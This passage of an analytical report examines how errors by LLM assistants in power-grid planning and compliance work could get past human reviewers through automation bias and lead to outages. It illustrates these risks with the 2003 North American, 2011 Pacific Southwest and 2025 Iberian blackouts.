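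Data can also become outdated during a conversation. GridMind saves solved cases and reuses them unless its record of changes shows that they are out of date. This saves time and works for a test grid that only the user can change. On a real grid, a field crew can open a switch without telling the assistant. If that change does not reach the record, the assistant will answer using a saved case that no longer matches the grid.

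Mistakes can also enter after the simulation. In Tsybina and colleagues' study, the user asked the agent to add a 100 MW load, about the size of a large data centre, at a weakly connected bus. The simulator correctly showed the voltage there fall from 1.096 to 0.937 times its normal value, a drop of 0.159. In two of its 30 sessions, GLM-5.3 gave the starting voltage as 0.963, which was the lowest on the grid and belonged to a different bus. That starting voltage would make the drop only 0.026, about a sixth of the true figure.

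The agent's verdict was still correct in both sessions. But a planner who used the reported drop to judge whether the bus could supply another large customer would be badly misled. Software that traces each number in a report to the simulator's output would miss the mistake, because 0.963 was in the output.

### From test grids to real ones

The standard grids with 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses represent parts of the American Midwest in the early 1960s, and the 39-bus grid represents New England. They let researchers repeat the same test, but planning models of the large North American grids have tens of thousands of buses. Some of the old grids don't meet the limits that researchers apply to them. In Rojas and colleagues' example, the 14-bus grid has three buses above the permitted voltage before anything has gone wrong.

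Grid size matters most when the LLM has to search the grid or do the calculation itself. The repair agent's success rate fell by more than half between 14 and 57 buses. Tsybina and colleagues' agents had no trouble with 10,000 buses, but there the simulator handled the grid and the LLM only had to specify one change and one fault. Success on a large grid is therefore weak evidence of the LLM's ability if the user has already made the difficult choices.

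Test grids also give every line a known status and every load an exact value, while a real control room works with failed meters, temporary ratings and equipment under repair. None of these studies deliberately gave an agent an outdated rating or a wrong switch position to see whether it would detect the error, so they don't estimate how often bad data would lead to a bad recommendation.

A real utility would make the agent's job easier in some ways. Its software already tests thousands of outages, so the agent could read those results instead of choosing its own sample. The agent could also look up the utility's written operating limits, which take voltage and stability into account. Newer models may also choose their simulations better, since several of those tested were already old.

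A utility could get more relevant evidence by testing the agent on saved cases of its own grid, for which its engineers already know the correct limits. It could plant a few errors, such as a line that the grid model shows in service but a crew has disconnected, and count how often the agent approves an unsafe plan. The count should include plans that pass every check on the current grid but fail if one more line is lost.

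## Would the person checking the answer catch the error?

Most of the tools described so far, including eGridGPT and PJM's chatbot, depend on a person to approve their output. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) argues that only people can, for now, take responsibility for running a system as critical as the grid. But approval protects the grid only if the person notices when the answer is wrong.

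### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to mention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the usual names for the two results. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, such as turning down the wrong generator because the assistant suggested it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. For example, an analyst might ask which security standards changed this quarter and update only four procedures because the assistant listed four of the five changes.

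Omissions are harder to catch. The analyst can look up all four standards the assistant listed and find that everything it wrote about them is correct. To discover the missing fifth, the analyst needs a complete list from another source, which would make the assistant's list largely unnecessary.

Researchers raised this concern about nuclear power plants in the late 1980s, long before LLMs, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023). Two of them, Knee and Schryver, warned that operators who did not fully understand an automated system might fall into "blind reliance" and accept its control actions without question.

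*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a cockpit simulator study in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said they would not. A utility therefore learns little from asking its staff whether they would check an assistant's answer.

### What wrong advice does to professionals

The best recent evidence on LLM advice comes from medicine. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors planted by the researchers. About 70% of the physicians consulted the tool, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training of that kind does not remove the problem.

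*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) counted how often pathologists abandoned a correct judgement after seeing an AI's estimate. They estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, saw the AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct judgement in the other 38. The study reports those 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the pathologists must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice.

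Automation bias may be weaker in ordinary work than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting the bias had used online workers with little reason to care about the task. Of seven studies in which experts did a task that resembled their own job, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none.

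Ability and background also seem to matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. The cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. A trained system operator may do at least as well as the cadets on a problem that is easy to recognise, but would want advice on the harder ones.

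### Why people check less

People stop checking a tool that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
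|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misread without a suggestion. But almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so they had plenty of opportunity to become suspicious.

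Trust also tends to grow where people are least able to check the assistant's answers. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people trusted an automated aid more after it succeeded and less after it failed. A success raised trust more if the person had failed the same task. An assistant that correctly explains an obscure exception may therefore gain the most trust from an analyst who could not have worked it out and could not tell if the next explanation were wrong.

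Fluent explanations probably make the person checking more likely to miss an error, but the evidence is thin. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) states that such explanations make LLM advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly.

There is better evidence that explanations do not protect users from bad advice. In a trial that Stein describes, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A larger study tested 450 nursing students and 12 nurses on monitoring patients remotely. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), annotations of the patient data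 had very little influence compared with a solid red bar showing the AI's prediction. When the prediction was badly wrong, participants' judgement became much worse, even though the annotations did not support the prediction.

Explanations can help when checking is easy compared with doing the task, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. A quotation from R13 is easy to check, but to check a paragraph on why a switching plan is safe, the operator has to run the calculation.

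The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if the fix required extra effort or if they already had a favourable view of AI. An assistant's approval screen with one button for "accept" and a five-field form for "reject" will therefore lower the number of errors that people report.

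Time pressure has a less clear effect. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up correct judgements about 7% of the time with or without it, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. The paper bases this on descriptive statistics alone, because too few cases remained for a stronger analysis.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a utility's staff ask an assistant 200 questions a week and 5% of the answers, or ten, are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of those errors, two get through, or 1% of all answers. In general, the share of all answers that are wrong and get past reviewers is *e*(1 − *c*), where *e* is the assistant's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch.

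The 80% is an assumption. The next table replaces it with rates from the experiments above. Those experiments involved very different tasks, so the table shows only how much the result depends on the reviewer. The last column gives the accuracy reviewers would observe if they counted every missed error as a correct answer.

| Errors caught | Where the rate comes from | Wrong answers that get through each week | Accuracy as reviewers see it |
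|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Cadets, easy tasks | 0.8 | 95.4% |
| 80% | Assumption | 2 | 96% |
| 45.5% | Very experienced radiologists | 5.5 | 97.7% |
| 19.8% | Inexperienced radiologists | 8 | 99% |

The assistant is right 95% of the time in every row, but it appears more accurate as people check less. Reviewers count each error they miss as another correct answer, which gives them a reason to check even less. If the catch rate falls steadily from 80% to 50% over a year, 182 wrong answers get through, compared with 104 if it stays at 80%.

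A more accurate assistant can make up for this. At a 1% error rate, only two answers a week are wrong, so even without any checking, no more errors would get through than with the first assistant and its careful reviewers. A utility may gain more from a better assistant than from reminding reviewers to be vigilant. But the few remaining errors may involve the exceptions and unusual grid conditions that people also find hardest.

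A second reviewer helps only if they check independently. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors and make unrelated mistakes would let through 0.4 wrong answers a week. If the second reviewer misses whatever the first one missed, two a week still get through. Stein cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag, which suggests that a utility should not count on reaching 0.4.

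### An analyst with days, an operator with minutes

A compliance analyst may have weeks before a new procedure takes effect, but checking all 200 answers each week at 15 minutes apiece would take 50 hours, more than one full-time job. The analyst will probably check only the answers that look odd, which would leave out wrong guidance that sounds confident.

Slow review can miss errors too. Stein, who writes about the review of nuclear safety documents, expects reviewers to get used to a reliable tool over months and to accept its summary of a long submission instead of reading it. In a chain of reviewers, each may assume that somebody else has checked. He bases this warning on other fields because regulators have made little use of such tools so far. He thinks slow review also protects against errors, because several people handle each document and have to write down their reasons, but this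 protection disappears if reviewers copy their reasons from the AI.

A system operator has far less time. Suppose the flow on a line exceeds an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit, and the operator has 30 minutes to correct it. The assistant suggests lowering a power plant's output by 150 MW, and the plant can change its output by 10 MW a minute. The change takes 15 minutes, which leaves the operator at most 15 to understand the problem, check the suggestion and call the plant.

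*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) draws on interviews and two think-aloud control-room sessions with operators at TenneT, the grid operator for the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. When planning a day ahead, the operators have time to compare plans but cannot be sure of the weather, while in real time they know what the problem is but have to act fast. For real-time decisions, Koster and colleagues propose a tool that searches for a plan in under five minutes, with the operator narrowing the search to one region. The operator then evaluates the options and picks one.

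The operator can use a contingency analysis to test a suggested action against the physics of the grid, but the analyst has no program that can reliably test an interpretation of a legal duty. The operator also learns within minutes whether the overload has gone, while the analyst may wait years for an audit to reveal a mistake. However, the contingency analysis won't catch the error if it uses the same outdated line rating as the assistant, if there is no time to run it, or if the operator has stopped seeing a need for it.

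Human approval can fail badly when there is little time, as it did with the US Army's Patriot air defence system. During the Iraq war in 2003, its operators fired on a British and an American aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. The operators had the authority to overrule the system but little practical way of knowing when they should. Stein cites an analysis that blamed unwarranted trust in the system's classifications and too little emphasis on verifying them in training.

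### Almost nothing measured in grid control rooms

No published experiment appears to have measured how often certified system operators catch wrong advice from an LLM. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of a tool in use. It tested GridOptions, an optimisation program that TenneT's operators use to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. GridOptions is not an LLM, and it shows several possible plans with the evidence for and against each.

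All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part. They worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and four operators completed every task without help. The group scored 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. Three operators then used the tool freely and rated it easy to use and almost effortless.

Viebahn and colleagues never had GridOptions give poor advice, so their study shows that operators can use the tool, but not whether they would notice when it was wrong. Operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the substation drawing and see the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. That is sensible for a familiar plan, but the drawing is also where they could spot a wrong switch, so this deserves a follow-up.

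Research on other control rooms offers little evidence about whether the person checking an AI's answer would catch an error. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) found that people who trusted the AI in a simulated control room reacted faster and showed fewer physical signs of stress. Faster reactions could mean better decisions or less checking, and the correlation doesn't show which.

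In the nuclear industry, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation in a simulated emergency procedure, mainly to study workload and trust. The software followed a written procedure, unlike an LLM, which composes its own advice. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory and concluded that nobody had yet studied how the risks specific to nuclear plants affect trust in LLMs. They had begun experiments on whether colour-coding an LLM's confidence changes what users do. In a preface to its simulator research, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2022) acknowledges that much of its guidance on human factors comes from fields such as aviation and defence, with only a limited amount from experiments in a nuclear setting.

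The medical results are therefore the best available, but they apply imperfectly to power grids. A system operator works in a team with live measurements and a simulator, whereas a doctor usually judges one patient from incomplete signs. Those resources should help the operator catch some errors, though nobody has shown how many.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who no longer does the work may eventually lose the ability to judge it. Today's compliance staff learned the standards by reading them, and operators learned to recognise a bad plan by making plans. If an assistant takes over the routine cases, new staff get less of that practice. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, raises a similar worry that less human oversight will leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven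 decisions affect operations.

Users may not notice that they are losing skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people who had fluent help from an LLM felt they understood the subject well but had learned the least. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* draws on papers that warn of trainees accepting answers too early, but these are mostly opinion pieces and surveys. It is reasonable to expect grid staff to lose skill, but this has not been measured.

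Operators' own skills would matter most in the rare cases when the tool fails. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew attempted the wrong manual recovery. Stein cautions against blaming the crash on automation bias alone, but uses it to show how skills shaped by automation can fail when the automation stops. A severe storm could put a control room in a similar position by cutting off the measurements an assistant needs just when operators have the most decisions to make.

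### People make mistakes without an assistant too

A wrong answer that slips past a reviewer counts against the assistant only if the reviewer would have done better alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro tested this with 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 simulated consultations (*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 2026). Their assistant used GPT-4o with retrieval from more than 1,000 clinical guidelines, a design much like that of a compliance assistant.

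When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where they could see the suggestion, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The assistant may account for the 17-point difference, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Overall, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. However, the unaided doctors could not consult any outside reference, which favours the assistant, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes it. In an earlier trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians kept their usual references. Those who also had an LLM scored 76% and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the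 physicians without it, so people can also lose accuracy by rejecting or ignoring good advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), meta-analyses published this year found that clinicians with LLM help did better on average on several diagnostic measures, although the results varied a lot and the risk of bias was substantial.

Average gains can outweigh the harm from occasional bad advice. In the trial with biased predictions, accurate AI raised clinicians' accuracy by at least 2.9 points, while biased AI lowered it by 11.3. If those effects held elsewhere, an assistant that gave bad advice 5% of the time would still improve accuracy by 0.95 × 2.9 − 0.05 × 11.3 = 2.2 points. It would lower accuracy overall only if more than about 20% of its advice were bad. This is a strong argument for using an assistant on routine compliance questions. It is weaker for a control room, where one bad action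 during an emergency could outweigh years of small improvements.

Control rooms already have ways to catch human error. The person who receives a spoken switching instruction repeats it, and the operator confirms it. This read-back catches a misheard instruction, but not a bad decision that is repeated correctly. In the decision process that Choi and colleagues describe, operators also weigh recommendations from other operators and reach a consensus before anyone issues an instruction. A colleague who has not seen the assistant's suggestion would be a better check than one reading it on the same screen.

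An assistant can also check plans that operators have written. If operators make a mistake in 5% of their plans and the assistant catches 60% of those mistakes, 2% of plans would still contain one. The benefit would disappear if operators came to rely on the check and made mistakes in 12.5% of their plans, since the assistant would miss 40% of those and leave mistakes in 5% of plans again. Their error rate would have to rise two and a half times for that to happen, so this use looks safer than asking the assistant to propose the plan.

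To settle the matter, researchers would have to put certified operators in a control-room simulator and randomly assign scenarios to be handled with or without the assistant. Operators working without it would need their normal tools and colleagues. All the operators should first use the assistant for several weeks, so they have time to start trusting it. The researchers would then plant wrong advice and omissions in the assistant's answers at a realistic rate and count how many scenarios in each group end within every limit, including the N-1 rule.

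Such a trial would need many operators. If 20 operators each handled 40 scenarios with the assistant, and its advice was wrong in 5% of them, there would be only 40 errors to catch. A measured catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 12 points, or more if some operators were consistently better than others. With the eight operators who use GridOptions, there would be 16 errors and a margin of about 20 points. Several grid companies would probably have to run the same test together. A compliance trial would be easier to arrange, because analysts could answer settled questions at their own desks, but it should also run for months, since the catch rate may fall after the first week.

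## How could wrong advice lead to an outage, damaged equipment or an injury?

A wrong answer that gets past the person checking it can cause physical harm only if it becomes an instruction, a plan or a setting and then gets past the other barriers that grid companies have built against human error. Some of these barriers are people with minutes to act. Others are protective relays, which measure current or voltage and open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when the reading crosses a threshold. An error in a setting or a compliance document may go unnoticed for months or years before it reaches either kind of barrier.

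| Error | When it usually comes to light | What would normally stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed contingency or wrong operating limit | Minutes to a day | Next-day study, contingency analysis, system operator |
| Wrong emergency procedure | Minutes | Operator's training, live readings, reliability coordinator |
| Wrong setting, rating or maintenance interval | Months or years | Engineering review, tests, audits |
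| Wrong switching or isolation step | Minutes to hours | Second reader, locks and tags, voltage test, grounding |

### From a missed contingency to a cascade

Suppose a planner in the earlier example, where the district uses 300 MW but can safely import only 280 MW over its three lines, each with an emergency rating of 140 MW, accepts an assistant's advice to import all 300 MW while the local plant is shut. The next-day study should catch the mistake. If it does not, the control room's contingency analysis is the next check. Once warned, the operator can find 20 MW inside the district or, if that is not possible, cut off 20 MW of demand.

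If the control room misses the error too, nothing happens until a line trips. The other two lines then run 7% above their rating, heat up and sag, and the operator has perhaps a few minutes to unload them. If one sags into a tree before that happens, the last line has to carry 300 MW, more than twice its rating. Its relay correctly disconnects it to prevent damage, and the district loses power. In a larger grid, the power would shift to neighbouring lines and overload those, which is how a cascade spreads.

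Automatic load shedding is the last barrier. Relays cut off blocks of customers when frequency or voltage falls too low, to keep the rest of the grid running.

### Cutting off customers too late, or for nothing

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reproduces the NERC rules in force in 2003, which distinguished a shortage of power from a transmission emergency, in which one more failure could threaten the grid. In a shortage, the operator buys power from neighbouring grids. But in the district, after one line has failed, imported power overloads the other two, so an assistant that retrieves the shortage procedure would make the overload worse. Cutting off 20 MW of demand in time would have kept the other 280 MW supplied, while a delay could black out all 300 MW.

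The opposite mistake is to cut off customers unnecessarily. The same rules allowed operators to reduce demand to relieve an overload only "if all other means fail". An assistant that omits that condition might recommend the cut while a power plant in the district still has spare capacity.

The first safeguard is the operator's training. The second is the live readings, which soon show that the flow is not falling. The reliability coordinator can also see the overload and order a cut, but all of this has to happen within minutes.

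A delay can injure people. Stewart and colleagues mention a woman who climbed onto a live transformer. Operators had to disconnect the equipment quickly, even though this caused a local outage. They want any AI used in such decisions to treat a temporary loss of power as better than a wildfire, a severe injury or a death. Those priorities are right, though an outage can also endanger people, such as those who depend on medical equipment at home.

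### A wrong setting that waits for a fault

Suppose a solar plant must stay connected at voltages up to 440 kilovolts (kV). Its engineer asks an assistant for the relay setting and gets 425 kV with no time delay. A colleague who reviews the settings sheet may notice the error. If not, a technician tests the relay, but the test will miss the error if it checks only whether the relay opens at the voltage on the sheet. The grid operator could still catch it by comparing the setting with its requirements. If nobody does, the plant may run normally for years, because the voltage rarely reaches 425 kV. When it does, the plant will disconnect just as the grid needs it.

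A threshold that is too high causes the opposite problem, since the relay stays closed while a transformer overheats. An equipment rating that is too high in the grid model can cause similar damage, because operators will overload the equipment without seeing a warning.

Maintenance intervals are harder to check by looking at the equipment. If an assistant says to service a circuit breaker every six years and the manual says three, the breaker may work every time the operator uses it and then stick during a fault. Breakers farther away then have to open instead, which cuts off a larger area and lets the fault current flow for longer. The main safeguards are the manual and the maintenance audit, and both depend on someone opening the manual. Stewart and colleagues warn that reliance on AI may reduce manual checks and lead to "latent failures that go unnoticed until critical".

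### A line that is still live

Before a crew works on a line, someone writes a switching order, which lists the breakers and switches to open and the sequence for opening them. An assistant drafting the order might omit the step that disconnects a battery plant that can feed the line from its far end. A second person should compare the draft with the network drawing. The read-back between the operator and the field worker will not reveal the missing step. The crew then locks and tags the open switches so that nobody closes them by mistake, but this procedure, called lockout and tagout, also covers only the switches on the list.

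The last two barriers, in which the crew tests the line for voltage and then connects it to the ground, do not depend on the document. The test would detect voltage from the battery plant, if the crew does it. A relay is no substitute for these steps, because even the fraction of a second it takes to act may be too long for someone touching the line.

Stewart and colleagues note that companies verify lockout and tagout by hand because lives depend on accuracy. The danger is that a hurried crew might rely on an assistant's assurance that a line is dead and skip the test. Dairyland Power Cooperative, a rural utility group, already has a private generative AI platform called VoltWrite, and one of its uses is to support field inspectors through augmented-reality glasses. Inspection is very different from switching, but the same glasses could display a switching order.

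Majumder, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models*, found that they could trick GPT models into unsafe responses, and that small changes in a prompt changed the models' answers and code. Those models are now old, and newer ones are probably more consistent, but a switching order leaves very little room for variation because the right steps in the wrong sequence can injure someone.

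Switching can also damage equipment. After a line trips, the alternating voltages at its two ends can drift out of step. FERC and NERC (2012) warn in their report on the 2011 blackout that reconnecting the line when the voltages are too far out of step could damage generators or make the whole system unstable. They found that operators lacked effective tools and instructions for this situation. If an assistant advises closing the breaker without asking how far out of step the voltages are, an operator who follows that advice could cause this damage or instability.

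### August 2003: the alarms had failed

The reports on the 2003, 2011 and 2025 blackouts show how poor information can harm a grid, but any conclusion about AI assistants drawn from them is inference. Control rooms had no generative AI in 2003 or 2011, and the investigators of the 2025 blackout did not examine what an assistant would have changed.

The 2003 blackout began in Ohio shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August. According to *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), the interim official report, it affected an area with about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for two days. FirstEnergy, the utility at the centre of the blackout, ran the grid in northern Ohio. It had allowed trees to grow too close to its lines, and they put three 345 kV lines and one 138 kV line out of service.

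FirstEnergy's main monitoring and alarm system had failed, so its operators did not know how bad things were and did not react. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the company had no procedure to make sure operators knew whether their tools were working, no effective way for computer staff to tell them, no effective test after repairs, and no backup. FirstEnergy also did not routinely run an effective contingency analysis. The regional coordinator, MISO, could not make up for these failures because its state estimator lacked live data from a line belonging to another Ohio utility.

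An assistant connected to the dead alarm system would probably have made this worse. If operators had asked it for a summary, it might have reported that there were no new alarms, which was true and would have reassured them. An assistant that also read the computer staff's repair log could have told the operators that the alarms were down. A much simpler program that sounds a buzzer when data stop arriving would have done that more reliably, though neither tool would have fixed the problem of the untrimmed trees.

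More directly relevant to compliance support, the task force found that some of NERC's requirements were ambiguous enough for FirstEnergy to read them as permitting practices inadequate for reliable operation. FirstEnergy's voltage criteria did not reflect when the grid would actually become unstable, and the regional council never reviewed them independently. An assistant asked whether those criteria satisfied NERC's policy might well have answered yes, and could have cited the text. That answer might even have been defensible based on the wording, but the Cleveland-Akron area would still have been exposed to a voltage collapse.

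### September 2011: eleven minutes

On a hot afternoon in September 2011, a single 500 kV line in Arizona tripped, and eleven minutes later San Diego and much of the surrounding region had no power. The line had faulted during maintenance work (Mirheydar, 2012, *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations*). FERC and NERC count 2.7 million customers without power. A customer is one meter, and utilities often multiply by two or three to estimate the number of people, which gives roughly 5 to 8 million. Water and sewage pumps stopped, and sewage spills closed beaches.

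The N-1 rule is meant to prevent the loss of one line from causing a blackout like this. FERC and NERC concluded that the companies were not running the grid in a secure N-1 state, mainly because of weak planning and poor awareness of conditions on neighbouring grids. The operating limits for the failed line and for the main route into San Diego from the north were invalid because the studies behind them had left out the effects of protection systems. Even if operators stayed within the limits on their screens, a single failure could therefore still cause a blackout.

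When the line tripped, its power moved to smaller lines farther north and overloaded two transformers at Coachella Valley. The transformers had an emergency rating of 110% of normal, and their owner had set the relays to disconnect them at 127%. Because the gap was so narrow, the relays disconnected the transformers before operators had time to reduce the load. Operators normally have up to 30 minutes to make the grid N-1 secure again after a loss, nearly three times as long as the whole event lasted.

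An assistant in the control room would have changed little during those 11 minutes, but it could have misled people beforehand. The same line had tripped several times, most recently in July, without a cascade. A planner who asked an assistant to search the outage logs would have received an accurate and reassuring history. The assistant would also have treated the invalid limits as valid unless someone had told it otherwise.

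Document search might have helped, though. The companies did not count the local 92 kV network as part of the bulk electric system, although some earlier studies had shown that it affected the larger grid. Assistants are well suited to finding forgotten studies, but the result would have depended on the question. Asking whether the network was part of the bulk electric system would tend to produce an answer about its legal category, whereas asking whether it could overload if the 500 kV line tripped might have brought up the studies.

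FERC and NERC note that weak planning and awareness had also contributed to the 2003 blackout. NERC's standards had become mandatory in the meantime, but this did not ensure that companies had usable information.

### April 2025: too fast for advice

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Unlike the other two, it started with voltage that was too high. The grid had begun to oscillate twice in the half hour before. Operators calmed the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which pushes voltage up.

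ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
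| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and caused the next plant to disconnect. The loss of synchronism came 22 seconds after the Granada trip. An operator could perhaps have read an assistant's suggestion in that time, but not checked it and carried it out.

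Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators connected them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the collapse, because it was meant for a shortage of generation. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that this kind of load shedding can make an overvoltage worse.

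Many power plants also had protection settings that did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some plants disconnected at voltages where the rules required them to stay connected, and some disconnected instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. This was within the normal European range, although the relay that tripped the transformer was on its 220 kV side.

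The parties stress different causes. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion", and it recommended reviewing the settings that led to disconnections it considered incorrect. EPRI's review, which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, gives more weight to voltage control and the operators' actions. ENTSO-E's panel, with 49 members from grid operators and regulators, found no single root cause. The panel's conclusion deserves the most trust, although Red Eléctrica also had a seat on it.

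An assistant could have done harm during the morning. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage, and notes that grid security assessment tools typically run every five or ten minutes, so quick switching can outpace them. An assistant working from the last completed assessment would have based its next recommendation on outdated grid conditions, and faster advice might only have led to more switching.

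An assistant might have been more useful in the months before the blackout. Plants had often disconnected because of high voltage, and EPRI treats those trips as symptoms of a deeper problem. The panel now wants grid operators to investigate every unexpected trip and verify protection settings. An assistant could have sorted trip reports and compared thousands of settings sheets with the rules, leaving an engineer to check the mismatches. It could also have flagged a generator that became unavailable the night before the blackout and that nobody replaced. This kind of review is the most plausible benefit in the three cases, but it depends on companies having submitted accurate settings.

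### Why slow errors may matter as much as control-room advice

A wrong suggestion to an operator gets immediate attention and is often corrected at once, but a wrong setting can stay in place until conditions arise in which nobody has time to correct it. Suppose those conditions occur at random, once a year on average. A bad setting left for five years would be in place for about five of these events, while a bad suggestion that affects the grid for a random half hour has about a 1 in 17,500 chance of coinciding with one. Longer exposure clearly adds to the risk, though the true difference is much smaller than these figures suggest because operators ask for advice when the grid is already under stress.

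Many plants can also fail at once if they share the same wrong setting. Power Magazine reports that some large Spanish generators appeared to use the manufacturer's default settings for voltage support instead of the full range that the grid rules required. An LLM may be prone to the same mistake, because a default appears in far more documents than the correct value for a particular plant. If engineers at 50 plants ask the same assistant and get the same default, their plants will all respond to a disturbance in the same way. The grid may not survive losing all 50, even if it could survive losing one. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage among the operational risks of AI.

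The slow route offers more chances to catch an error, because several people can review a setting without hurrying. In Spain, though, the wrong settings remained in place despite any reviews that took place, even though the equipment was among the most closely regulated in the country. Assistants are spreading fastest in document work, where users may not think of themselves as operating the grid.

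### What the record of harm can show

None of the three blackouts was caused by a generative assistant. The first two happened long before such tools existed, and ENTSO-E traces the third to voltage control, plant behaviour and manual switching. Stewart and colleagues rank the possible consequences of AI errors by judgement, not by incident counts. These sources don't show whether an assistant has already contributed to an outage or an injury elsewhere.

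Even a record with no harm would be weak evidence of safety while use is so limited. Most of the known tools search documents or are still in trials, and few are closely involved in operating equipment. If operators had followed an assistant's advice 1,000 times without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about three in 1,000 decisions, which would be far too high for advice during emergencies.

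Most errors that take years to cause trouble would also be missing from an early record. If a wrong setting takes five years on average to cause trouble, and the chance of trouble stays constant over time, only about 18% of the wrong settings engineers enter today would cause trouble within a year.

Investigators may also not check whether an assistant was involved. The 2003 task force deliberately linked causes to the organisations whose duty was to anticipate problems and prepare for them. Using that method, investigators would report an assistant's wrong relay setting as the utility's failure to check its settings. This is a sensible way to assign duties, but the report would not show where the setting came from. Incident forms may have the same effect if they cover which equipment failed and who operated it, but not which software drafted the procedure.

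The record would miss benefits for similar reasons. If an assistant finds a bad setting and an engineer corrects it, the plant stays connected during the next voltage spike and nobody has anything to report. Stewart and colleagues argue that going without AI can also cause harm. They rate the consequences as high for fault detection, where slow manual work can prolong outages and leave a fallen line live. Their rating covers AI in general, and much fault-detection software contains no LLM.

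## Which rules apply to the assistant itself, and who answers for its mistakes?

If an engineer enters a wrong relay setting that an assistant suggested, the utility is responsible, because NERC's standards bind the company and not its software. A utility can also break a rule just by installing an assistant that can read protected information or connect to protected systems without the required controls.

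### What staff may send to an outside model

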